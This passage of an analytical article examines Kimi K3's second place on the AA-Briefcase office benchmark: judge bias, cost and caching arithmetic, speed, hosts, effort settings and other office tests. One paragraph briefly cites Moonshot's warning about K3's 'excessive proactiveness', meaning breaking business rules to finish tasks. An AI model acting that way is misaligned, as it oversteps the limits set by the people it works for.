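| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1660 | 1501 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 1492 | 1347 |

K3's ten-point lead over Fable 5 on analysis implies that it would win 51% of their head-to-head comparisons, effectively a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol should beat K3 on presentation about three-quarters of the time.

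K3 was at least level with the overall leader on analysis, but a model far below it overall beat it on presentation. This is better evidence of a weakness in presentation than the 283-point gap between K3's ratings for analysis (1754) and presentation (1471). The two ratings come from separate sets of comparisons, and models may be more spread out in one than in the other, so the gap doesn't measure how much better K3 is at analysis.

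Presentation also explains how GPT-5.6 Sol finished only 42 points behind K3 despite passing far fewer checks. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish weights for the three parts of the score, and its method is more complicated than taking an average, but a simple average gives a rough estimate. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol's 189-point lead in presentation would have narrowed the gap in the headline score by 63 points. K3 would therefore have gained about 105 points from the checks and analysis together, and GPT-5.6 Sol's presentation would have offset about 60 percent of that.

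The same arithmetic suggests that K3 would have come first, at about 1606, if its files had looked as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But presentation probably wasn't the main reason it finished behind Fable 5. In June, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. If they were still level in July, Fable 5 was only about 21 points ahead of K3 on presentation, which would account for 7 of the 31 points between them. K3's small lead in analysis would have narrowed the gap by 3. The remaining 27 would come from the checks, where Fable 5's pass rate was five percentage points higher.

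For many offices, weak presentation is the easiest of K3's faults to tolerate. An employee can move a sound analysis into the company's slide template without rereading the source files, but would have to reread them to correct a wrong forecast. The presentation score may also reflect more serious problems, such as a chart that is hard to read or a spreadsheet that others can't follow. Artificial Analysis did not separate out these problems in the July result.

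### Viewing the finished pages

At launch, the models with the best presentation were also the ones that most often turned their finished pages into images and looked at them. Fable 5 viewed images about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini viewed them twice, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once in ten tasks, so it usually submitted files it had never looked at.

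Artificial Analysis presented this under the heading "Visual review improves presentation quality". That is plausible, since text that runs off a slide is obvious in an image and easy to miss in code, but the figures show only a correlation. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from the same developer and were also the two best models overall, so they might have made better slides even without viewing them as images. A fairer test would run the same model with and without the image viewer.

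The company gave no image-viewing count for K3 in July, so it is impossible to tell whether K3 skipped this step or looked at its pages and failed to improve them. K3 can process images, so it had the same opportunity as Fable 5. It also took more turns, averaging 83 per task against 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol presented its work much better in far fewer turns, which suggests that K3 didn't simply run out of time to tidy up.

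Telling K3 to check each slide before finishing might improve the slides if it rarely looks at them now, but would mostly add time and cost if it already looks and misses the faults.

### How secure second place was

Artificial Analysis gave no confidence intervals with the July result, so it is hard to say whether a difference of 31 or 42 points is real or due to chance.

Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard does give intervals. In December, they were 7 to 12 points in each direction for the top 15 entries, under a later method of fitting the ratings. If the July ratings had margins of 10 points, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 14 points. Both of K3's gaps would be much larger than that, so its second place would look safe.

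The margins of error may have been wider in July, because K3 was new and had fewer comparisons. On GDPval-AA, systems-analysis.ru recorded margins of roughly 25 to 40 points on 1 July. If each rating had a margin of 30 points, the margin on the difference between two ratings would be about 42 points, the same as K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 could then have ranked anywhere from first to third. Its published rating moved by no more than five points between 17 and 23 July, but this is only weak evidence for the narrower margins, since later ratings presumably reused the earlier comparisons.

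The head-to-head comparisons can show quite precisely how K3's files from July compare with its rivals' files, but not how K3 would do on a second attempt at the tasks. Even a narrow confidence interval therefore leaves out an important source of luck. Between two evenly matched models, a margin of error of 10 Elo points corresponds to about 1.4 percentage points in the win rate. Reaching that precision would take around 4,600 independent comparisons, but each model has only 91 sets of files, so the comparisons must use the same files dozens of times.

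If a model's share of wins on a task typically varies by 20 percentage points between attempts, and all three parts of the score rise and fall together, the gap between two models would vary by about 21 Elo points. Luck would affect both the July test and any repeat by this much. On these rough assumptions, a repeat would put K3 ahead of Fable 5 about one time in seven and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of K3 about one time in 13. K3's second place more likely than not reflected how the three models compare on these tasks, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far too large to be luck.

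### Which models judged K3

The pairwise judges are AI models from companies whose products compete with K3. The current panel is Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That panel almost certainly didn't judge K3's July result, because Artificial Analysis published its first results for Opus 5 three days after that result.

The July judges were probably Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Kira named those three in June as the panel for every comparison, and nothing indicates a change in the following four weeks. If so, the panel included no Moonshot model, and K3 competed against one of its judges, Opus 4.8, and against newer relatives of two of them, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

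Artificial Analysis assigns each comparison to one of the three judges instead of having the panel vote, and each judge decides a similar share. If one judge favours models from its own family, the other two dilute the effect across many comparisons, but there is no second judgment to correct the ones it decides.

If the two other judges were neutral, the Claude judge would have to give Fable 5 about 20 extra wins per 100 comparisons to account for its whole lead over K3. That would raise Fable 5's overall share of wins by nearly 7 per 100, or about 46 Elo points in each of the two judged parts. In a simple average with the checks, this comes to 31 points, which is the size of the lead. Such a bias would be very large, and K3's slightly higher rating for analysis is some evidence against it.

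K3's second place is less exposed to the problem of judges favouring models from their own developer. If GPT-5.5 favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, K3's true lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger than 42 points. The bias could help K3 only if a judge preferred K3's style. For example, if Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, which is disputed, a Claude judge might also favour K3 because its writing resembles Fable 5's.

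### How far AI judges can be trusted

Researchers who build tests of professional work treat self-preference as a problem. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, collected more than 7,000 expert judgments of whether an AI answer met a given criterion. The experts had doctorates in physics or chemistry, or business degrees with a background in finance or consulting. The team then designed AI judges to reduce "self-enhancement bias", the tendency of an AI judge to score its own answers too generously.

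Other evidence supports the mixed panel. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) used several AI judges to grade work in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, and found that their grades correlated highly with human grades. Artificial Analysis checked the three-model panel on its Harvey legal test for self-preference and found "minimal bias". In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders on three question-answering tests with a model it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment.

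This evidence all comes from judges that grade an answer against a written criterion or a reference answer. A judge has more freedom when it decides which of two presentations looks more professional, so its own preferences affect the result more. In its description of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis explains why it uses a panel of judges but does not report how much bias remains.

OpenAI's work on GDPval, the set of tasks behind GDPval-AA, is a closer match. OpenAI had professionals compare deliverables without knowing who made them, then built an automated grader to imitate their choices. According to systems-analysis.ru, the grader agreed with human experts about 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71 percent. The low agreement among experts also shows how much these judgments depend on taste. AA-Briefcase uses different graders, and those newer models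 may do better.

Random errors by judges would shrink K3's lead over Opus 4.8 but not change the order, because only errors that consistently favour one model can do that. If K3 deserved to win 76 of 100 comparisons and the judges reversed a fifth of the verdicts at random, K3 would still win about 66, and its lead would fall from 196 points to about 112.

Polished presentation is one likely source of such errors. In OpenAI's study, Claude Opus 4.1 led partly because of its better formatting, even with human judges. This should affect AA-Briefcase less, because it compares presentation separately. K3's tie with Fable 5 on analysis is a small piece of evidence that the separation works, since a tie would have been unlikely if presentation had strongly influenced those ratings. A judge asked which work is more thorough might still favour the longer document, and Artificial Analysis has not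 published the files' lengths.

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using comparisons. In Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench*, researchers generated AI answers at three intended levels of quality and tested which grading method ranked them in the intended order. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Pairwise comparisons scored 0.908 and rubrics scored 0.150, and comparisons did better with both human and AI judges. They also took people less than half as long.

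That result suggests that a benchmark based only on checks would miss real differences in quality, but it doesn't make K3's analysis rating more reliable than its pass rate. Snorkel AI recommends comparisons for work with no verifiable right answer, whereas many AA-Briefcase checks concern facts in the source files. The study also used deliberately different quality levels, and the differences between K3 and Fable 5 may be much subtler.

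### The missing human score

Artificial Analysis sets the AA-Briefcase scale by giving GPT-5.5 at medium effort a score of 1000. K3 scored 1543, well above GPT-5.5 at that setting. The benchmark has no rating for human professionals, so K3's score doesn't show whether a manager should prefer its work to a consultant's.

A score of 1000 represents human performance on GDPval-AA but not on AA-Briefcase, so it is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the new GDPval-AA scale on 16 June, two days before it launched AA-Briefcase. On that scale, Fable 5 scored 1818 and Opus 4.8 scored 1638. Taken literally, Fable 5's score implies that a human professional's work would beat the model's in fewer than one comparison in 100.

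This result is startling because when OpenAI used human experts as judges in 2025, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than professionals on just under half of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so both figures could be right. But AI judges produced the newer figure, and a human panel would be a useful check on it.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI, has criticised GDPval-AA on similar grounds. In April, he praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency but said that having one Gemini model judge answers to public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026). After the June update, he objected that the test still relied on AI judges and that it was unclear where the human rating came from, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA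 v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026).

AA-Briefcase avoids part of this criticism because its tasks are private and it uses three judges. But the judges are still AI models, and there are no human ratings to compare their judgments with.

A human baseline would be expensive but feasible. The tasks in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* would take an expert 3.5 hours on average. At that rate, one attempt at all 91 AA-Briefcase tasks would take about 320 hours, or eight weeks full-time for one person. The actual time would probably be several times longer, because people read hundreds of files much more slowly than agents do, and the four projects need experts from different fields.

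Artificial Analysis could then grade the experts' files against the same checks and enter them in the same comparisons. If the experts passed 90 percent of the checks, K3's 51 percent would look poor. If they passed 55 percent, K3 would be close to professional standard on these tasks, and people would also miss many of the checks it failed.

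## Evidence from cost and time figures

K3's average task on AA-Briefcase cost $10.57 and took 56.4 minutes. Artificial Analysis calculates both figures from the number of tokens a model uses and from prices and speeds that it measures separately. Both figures can therefore change even if K3's token use stays the same.

### What a task cost in July

The Japanese news site Gigazine published costs for several of K3's rivals, and Artificial Analysis gave the same figure for Fable 5 in its 24 July article.

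| Model | Elo, 21 July | Cost per task | Turns per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | 67 | 22.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | $10.57 | 83 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1501 | less than K3 | 50 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1388 | $14.43 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1347 | $8.26 | 55 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 816 | about $1 | 54 | – |

K3 cost less than half as much as Fable 5 and 28 percent more than Opus 4.8. No cheaper model in the table scored higher than K3. Fable 5 scored higher in less than half the time, so K3's only advantage over it on these measures was its lower cost.

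Artificial Analysis gave no AA-Briefcase cost for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gigazine reported only that the cost was lower than K3's. A rough estimate based on the number of turns, explained below, is $6 to $9.50.

Sonnet 5's published cost of $14.43 per task uses the standard price, but Anthropic was selling the model at a one-third discount until 1 September, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) explains. If the discount also covered cached input, a task in July cost about $9.60, roughly a dollar less than with K3.

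K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Taboga (2026), of Italy's central bank, described it in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* as "a near-frontier model priced like one". In June, Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5.2 cost less than a quarter as much as Opus 4.8, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 4 cents per task. GLM-5.2 was cheaper than K3, but its work was much weaker, scoring almost 300 points lower.

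These sums are small compared with the cost of the people who use the results. Suppose an employee costs a company $60 an hour. K3 costs $11.73 less per task than Fable 5, which is equivalent to about 12 minutes of that employee's time. If Fable 5's higher pass rate saves the employee more than 12 minutes of corrections per task, Fable 5 is the cheaper choice. K3 costs $2.31 more per task than Opus 4.8, equivalent to just over two minutes of the employee's time, so even a small improvement in the work would justify the extra cost.

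### What the $10.57 paid for

According to Artificial Analysis, K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. The other $8.77, or 83 percent of the bill, must have paid for input tokens.

Gigazine divided the bill differently, labelling $5.86 as the cost of answers and $2.91 as the cost of reasoning. Answers and reasoning are both output, and at $15 per million tokens the two sums would pay for about 585,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as K3 wrote, so the labels must be wrong. The amounts are probably right, because subtracting them from $10.57 leaves exactly $1.80, the cost of the output. Perhaps Gigazine matched the segments of a chart to the wrong names.

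If so, the two sums are the costs of the two kinds of input, and the larger is probably for cached input. In that case, about 19.5 million input tokens per task came from the cache and about 970,000 were charged at full price, so about 95 percent of K3's input was cached. If the larger sum is for full-price input instead, the cached share would be 83 percent. This is an inference, because Artificial Analysis did not break down K3's bill in its July article.

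A real bill from the same month supports it. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), a blogger connected K3 to Anthropic's coding tool and published the totals for one session of 115 requests. The session used 13.64 million input tokens, of which 12.95 million came from the cache, and 82,307 output tokens. Moonshot's prices turn those counts into the second column here:

| Part of the bill | AA-Briefcase task | Coding session |
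|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $5.86 (55%) | $3.89 (54%) |
| New input | $2.91 (28%) | $2.07 (29%) |
| Output | $1.80 (17%) | $1.23 (17%) |
| Total | $10.57 | $7.18 |

The parts of the second column add up to one cent more than the total because of rounding. The proportions are almost the same for programming and for writing board papers. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two are different kinds of work, but both are long jobs in which an agent keeps rereading its own record. Artificial Analysis (2026) also wrote in September that most input tokens in its agent tests come from the cache.

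On these figures, K3 read about 20.5 million tokens per task, about 170 times as many as it wrote. It read an average of nearly 250,000 tokens per turn, about a quarter of its context window. If the record grew steadily, it would have reached about 500,000 tokens by the end of an average run, which is below Stirrup's default threshold for summarising. Most runs therefore probably ended before K3 lost any of its earlier reasoning.

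### Why extra turns cost so much

An agent's record gets longer with every turn, so a late turn costs more than an early one. Suppose each turn adds 6,000 tokens. The tenth turn then rereads 54,000 tokens and the 83rd rereads 492,000. Over the whole run, the agent rereads

6,000 × (83 × 82) / 2 ≈ 20.4 million tokens,

which is about what K3's bill implies. With 55 turns, the average for Opus 4.8, the total would be only 8.9 million. The amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so half as many turns again means more than twice the reading.

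The discount on cached input reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it. The research group Epoch AI calculates the cost of one request at the prices of Claude Opus 5, where a cached token costs a fiftieth as much as an output token. For a request with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, rereading the cached tokens accounts for 5 of the 8.1 cents.

The same arithmetic explains how K3 could cost more than Opus 4.8 despite its lower prices. Moonshot charges 60 percent of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 prices for new input, cached input and output. The blogger priced the coding session at both companies' rates and concluded that K3 was about 40 percent cheaper, which assumes that both models would use the same number of tokens. But K3 cost 28 percent more on AA-Briefcase, so it must have used about 2.1 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8. The difference in turns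 alone would produce about 2.3 times as much rereading, enough to account for the higher cost.

K3's cost advantage therefore depends on the length of the job. On the Intelligence Index, whose tasks are mostly shorter, K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A company that wants short reports from a few files might well find K3 cheaper.

The number of turns explains less of K3's tenfold increase in cost over K2.6. K2.6 averaged 54 turns and 42,000 output tokens. K3 wrote 2.9 times as much and, if K2.6's record grew as fast as K3's, reread about 2.4 times as much. Higher token prices probably account for the rest, a factor of three or four.

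For GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 turns that each added 6,000 tokens to the record would mean about 7.4 million input tokens in total. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens for new input and $30 per million for output. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI also takes 90 percent off cached input and charges 25 percent more for input that it stores in the cache. If the cache supplied 95 percent of the input, as it probably did for K3, the input would cost a little under $6. Output would add $3.60 if Sol wrote as much as K3. The weak point of this estimate is the assumption that both models add the same amount to the record at each turn.

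A company could cut K3's bill by keeping the record short. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default compresses its record before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the model can take in about a million. Compressing K3's record might lower the quality of its work, given Moonshot's warning about missing reasoning. Asking K3 to combine several small commands into one script would avoid that problem, because it reduces the number of turns while keeping the whole record.

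### The cache and Fable 5's fall in price

Artificial Analysis put Fable 5's cost at more than $31 per task in June and $22.30 by late July. In June the model wrote 139,000 tokens per task, which cost $6.95 at $50 per million. If Artificial Analysis did not rerun the tasks, output cost the same in July, and the whole decrease came from input, whose cost fell from about $24 to $15.35 per task.

The most likely reason is a new estimate of how much of that input came from the cache. Artificial Analysis keeps the token counts from the test run but applies the cached share it typically measures for the model, rather than the share it saw during the run. Because it keeps measuring that share, the reported cost of an old result can rise or fall without a new run or a change in list prices.

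A modest rise in the cached share would be enough to explain the fall in Fable 5's input cost. If Fable 5 had the same cache terms as Anthropic's other models, with 90 percent off for rereading and a 25 percent surcharge for storing, a rise from 90 to 97 percent would cut its input cost by about 37 percent. The actual fall was about 36 percent. The June estimate was also based on little evidence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before its suspension.

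The cost of Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index fell at about the same time, from about $1.97 at the end of June, as reported in The Decoder, to $1.80 in mid-July. This looks more like a recalculation than a change in one model.

Artificial Analysis may instead have tested Fable 5 again after its return. The model's time per task also fell, from about 28.5 minutes to 22.9, and a new run with fewer tokens would explain the drops in both cost and time. If the company only recalculated the figures, it would have had to use a higher speed as well as the larger cached share, which is quite possible because it also updates speeds.

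K3's own cost is just as sensitive to how much input comes from the cache. If the reading of its bill above is right, each percentage point of input read from the cache instead of billed at full price saves about 55 cents per task. K3 would cost about $8.50 per task with 99 percent of input cached, close to Opus 4.8, and about $13.50 with 90 percent cached. K3 was more expensive than Opus 4.8 at the cache rates of July 2026, and a customer whose software uses the cache poorly could pay well over $10.57 per task.

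### How the 56.4 minutes came about

Time per task is also a calculation. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it divides the output tokens by the model's typical speed and adds the time that the agent's tools took to run:

time = output tokens / speed + tool time

The company measured 139,000 tokens, about 91 tokens per second and 3.1 minutes of tool time for Fable 5. The formula gives 25.5 + 3.1 = 28.6 minutes, and the published estimate was 28.5 minutes.

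The company did not publish K3's speed or tool time with the July result, but the formula can also be used to estimate its speed. If K3's tools took about three minutes, as Fable 5's did, K3 spent the other 53.4 minutes writing 120,000 tokens, at about 37 tokens per second. A different assumption about tool time changes this estimate little. In June, tools took about 12 percent of the time across the models tested. For K3 that would be nearly seven minutes, and its speed would be 40 tokens per second.

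K3 produced fewer tokens than Fable 5 did in June, so the low speed of Moonshot's service accounts for practically all of the difference in their times. At Fable 5's June speed of 91 tokens per second, K3 would have finished in about 25 minutes. Artificial Analysis attributed K3's long time to its many turns and higher token use as well as the slow service, but under its formula a turn adds time only through the tokens it produces and the tools it uses. Token use better explains the increase in time since K2.6, which produced about a third as many tokens.

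Moonshot's speed varied a lot. The blogger who tried K3 in Claude Code cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of about 62 tokens per second from around 19 July, two days before the AA-Briefcase article. Taboga gives 32.9 for K3 and 73.4 for Fable 5. With three minutes of tool time, the same K3 files would count as 35 minutes of work at 62 tokens per second and 64 minutes at 32.9. Taboga also reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the launch because demand exceeded its capacity. Overloaded servers would explain the slow service, although the timing doesn't prove it.

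Other models' times also changed. Artificial Analysis reported about 20 minutes per task for GLM-5.2 on 18 June and 16.3 minutes on 24 June. It may have rerun the test within those six days, but a new speed measurement is a simpler explanation.

An actual user might have waited longer than 56.4 minutes. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defined speed as the rate after the first token of a reply arrived, which leaves out the wait for that token at every turn. In a September measurement of K3 at low effort, that wait was 3.84 seconds, which adds up to more than five minutes over 83 turns, and it could be longer with a large record. The 37 tokens per second is also only approximate, because Artificial Analysis measured speed in a standard token based on OpenAI's software, while developers bill in their own tokens.

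Artificial Analysis changed its definition of speed on 3 November. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, speed now includes the wait for the first token, and the measurements include agent sessions of many turns. Failed requests count as a speed of zero. Times on the current AA-Briefcase leaderboard are therefore not comparable with the 56.4 minutes from July.

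The hour matters little when an agent prepares a report overnight, and a company can run many agents at once. It matters more when a manager has to wait most of an hour for a corrected chart, especially if the new version also needs changes. Repeated corrections are likely, because K3 passed only about half of the checks.

### Other hosts after the release of the weights

After Moonshot released the weights, customers could use K3 on other companies' servers. By late September, Artificial Analysis had measured other hosts running K3 at three or four times the speed implied by the July result, also at max effort. The last column of the table applies the July formula to these speeds, with 120,000 tokens and three minutes of tool time.

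| Host | Tokens per second | Accuracy against reference | Estimated minutes per AA-Briefcase task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, July | about 37 | – | 56 |
| Databricks | 112 | 93% | 21 |
| Fireworks | 115 | 97% | 20 |
| Modal | 155 | 98% | 16 |

By these estimates, K3 would have been faster than Fable 5 was in July. The estimates are probably optimistic, because the speed tests at that time used requests of 10,000 tokens, while K3's record on AA-Briefcase averaged perhaps 250,000. Even so, the long time per task in July was largely due to Moonshot's service, and other hosts could shorten it without changing the model.

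A faster host may not deliver exactly the same model. Hosts can store the weights with less numerical precision, limit the length of replies or make mistakes in their software. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a test of how much accuracy each host preserves. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own machines, gives every host the same questions, and reports each host's result as a percentage of the result from its own machines. The questions cover tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents.

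Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists eleven hosts that offered K3 at max effort in November, with accuracy from 95 to 101 percent of the reference. Scores slightly above 100 are presumably chance. Most hosts were so close to the reference that their choice of software should hardly affect office work. Databricks had the lowest accuracy, at 95 percent, and limited K3's context to 205,000 tokens instead of a million. If the estimate from K3's bill is right, the average record on AA-Briefcase is longer than that limit, so an agent using Databricks would have to summarise its work partway through many tasks. Databricks' time of 21 minutes might come with a lower score.

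Moonshot's own service had the full context and 100 percent accuracy but was the least dependable of the eleven hosts, failing 8.8 percent of requests in November, counting errors, rate limits and timeouts. Eight of the other ten had no failures. Moonshot was also the slowest to begin an answer, at 48 seconds. Amazon Bedrock took about 20 seconds, with 99 percent accuracy and no failures.

Competition had much less effect on the price. Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks were still charging $3 for input and $15 for output in the autumn, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The model's size is one plausible reason, since every host needs a large group of chips to run it. Moonshot's licence may be another, because it requires big hosting companies to negotiate terms.

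Running K3 at low effort on an Intelligence Index task cost $2.37 with Moonshot and $3.44 with Baseten, although both charged the same for new input and output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, the Japanese edition of the comparison. Differences in caching are the most likely cause. Since most of K3's bill on AA-Briefcase was probably for cached input, a company choosing a host for long jobs should check how much input the host actually serves from its cache before looking at the list price.

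Speeds also change too quickly to base the choice on one measurement. At low effort, Nebius took 13.0 minutes for an Intelligence Index task in one set of measurements and 3.4 minutes in another.

### Low, high and max effort

Moonshot has since added the low and high effort settings that it promised at launch. On Moonshot's service, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 74 seconds before an answer began at max effort and 6 seconds at low effort.

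On AA-Briefcase, K3 loses most of its lead over older models when it runs at low effort. Artificial Analysis' September comparison, *Kimi K3 (low) vs. GPT-5.6 Luna (max)*, lists K3 at 987 points at low effort, more than 550 below its July score at max effort. By the Elo formula used in chess, K3 at low effort should win only about four of 100 comparisons against K3 at max. K3 at low effort would still be well ahead of K2.6.

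The low setting is also hard to justify on price. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 1339 at max effort in the same comparison, and OpenAI charged a fifteenth of K3's price for input. Artificial Analysis has not given an AA-Briefcase cost for K3 at low effort, but it would have to be very low to compete with Luna, which scored 350 points higher.

K3's high setting might be the sensible one for office work, but Artificial Analysis lists results only for low and max. It tested Opus 5 at several settings, which gives some idea of what to expect. Moving Opus 5 from max to high reduced its cost from $17.79 to $10.41 per task and its score from 1720 to 1606. If K3 lost as many points and saved the same proportion of its cost, it would score about 1430 at roughly $6.20 per task. It would then be cheaper than Opus 4.8 and score about 80 points higher. However, models respond differently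 to these settings, and K3's steep drop at low effort may begin well above that level.

Opus 5 also ended K3's price advantage within three days of the July result. At high effort, it cost 16 cents less per task than K3, scored 63 points higher and took 25.7 minutes.

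## Evidence from other tests of office work

On ten other tests of office and professional work, K3 ranked between first and third among the leading models of July 2026. Its second place on AA-Briefcase is consistent with those results, but its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on most of the other tests than on AA-Briefcase. K3 did worse on an exam-based test that depends on specialised knowledge.

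### K3's rank on other tests

GDPval-AA v2, Artificial Analysis's other main test of office work, has 220 public tasks from 44 occupations. One example task in Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and loudspeaker labelled.

On 17 July, Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1668, behind Fable 5 (1760) and ahead of Opus 4.8 (1600). Moonshot's model card gives the ratings of 23 July, when K3 was third with 1686, behind Fable 5 (1747) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1736). At the 23 July ratings, K3 should win about 63 of 100 comparisons against Opus 4.8, compared with 75 on AA-Briefcase on the same day.

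GDPval and APEX-Agents differ in how much an agent has to search. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, GDPval tasks come with only the information they need, while APEX-Agents tasks come with much more. APEX-Agents, a test by Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives agents no web access. It is therefore more like AA-Briefcase than GDPval is, and the top four models finished in the same order on APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase. This agreement is weak evidence because only 1.1 percentage points separated K3 from GPT-5.6 Sol. All 480 APEX-Agents tasks are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

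K3 ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, with a score of 53 percent. The automation company Zapier wrote the test's 657 private tasks, in which an agent works in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Programs check whether the right data ended up in the right place, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge's opinion. A task's score is the share of its objectives that the agent completes, or zero if the agent breaks a business rule. K3 therefore can't have won by breaking rules to finish tasks, which is mildly reassuring given Moonshot's warning about "excessive proactiveness".

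*Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Fable 5 led that test at its launch with 48.6 percent, just ahead of Opus 4.8 at 48.5. Fable 5's safeguards handed about 18 percent of the tasks to Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis thought this probably explained the narrow lead. I doubt that, because if Opus 4.8 did equally well on those tasks in its own run and in Fable 5's, the two models must also have been nearly level on the other 82 percent. To catch K3, Fable 5 would have had to beat Opus 4.8 by about 24 points on the tasks it handed over.

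The next table has the July scores from the model card. The first row is in Elo points and the others are percentages.

| Test | Run by | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Artificial Analysis | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |
| Harvey legal test, criteria met | Artificial Analysis | 94.6 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| APEX-Agents | APEX-Agents leaderboard | 41.0 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
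| CorpFin v2 | Vals AI | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Vals AI | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Moonshot | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Moonshot | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| AutomationBench, public tasks | Moonshot | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| JobBench | not stated | 54.3 | 57.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 |

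K3 came first on three of these tests, second on four and third on three. It beat Opus 4.8 on nine and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight, but Fable 5 on only three. Many of the gaps are too small to show which model is better. Moonshot chose which tests to include, so the results may make K3 look better than it is.

The card also lists K3's scores on AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and Harvey, but Moonshot copied them from Artificial Analysis, so they are not second measurements. Vals AI's three tests are separate evidence. K3 came second on corporate finance questions, second on research in company filings and third on legal research.

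Moonshot appears to have run three of the tests itself, and K3 was first on two of them. Artificial Analysis's result on Zapier's private tasks supports one of those wins. K3 won the other, the spreadsheet test, by a tenth of a point. Moonshot ran K3 in Anthropic's Claude Code for the spreadsheet test and OfficeQA Pro, so K3 didn't have the advantage of running in Moonshot's own software. The card has no description of JobBench and no information on who ran it, so that result deserves less weight.

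OfficeQA Pro, where K3 trailed Fable 5 by 6.6 points, has agents answer questions from a large collection of PDFs. Moonshot supplied every page as an image with no machine-readable text. K3 may have trailed because it had more trouble finding the right pages or combining information from them. Poor reading is probably not the main cause, because K3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on OmniDocBench, a test of converting document pages into text, according to the card.

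K3 ranked lower on a test of Japanese finance than on AA-Briefcase. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models three times each on questions from six professional exams held between May and August. Without tools, K3 averaged 79.9 percent, behind Fable 5 at 95.8 and Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash at 88.8. K3 came close to Fable 5 on bookkeeping but scored only 48.3 percent on the tax accountant exam, against Fable 5's 79.4. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of errors for most models. AA-Briefcase supplies most of the facts an agent needs, so this weakness would mostly not show in its scores.

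### Why K3 was cheap on one test and expensive on another

Artificial Analysis reports that K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than either model. K3 wrote 132 million tokens across the nine evaluations in the Index, 21 percent fewer than K2.6. On AA-Briefcase, it wrote nearly three times as many tokens as K2.6.

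These token counts are compatible because AA-Briefcase is a small part of the total. At 120,000 tokens per task, K3 wrote about 11 million tokens on all 91 tasks. Adding AA-Briefcase to the Index would still leave K3's token total about 16 percent below K2.6's, because K3 uses relatively few tokens on most questions but many on long projects.

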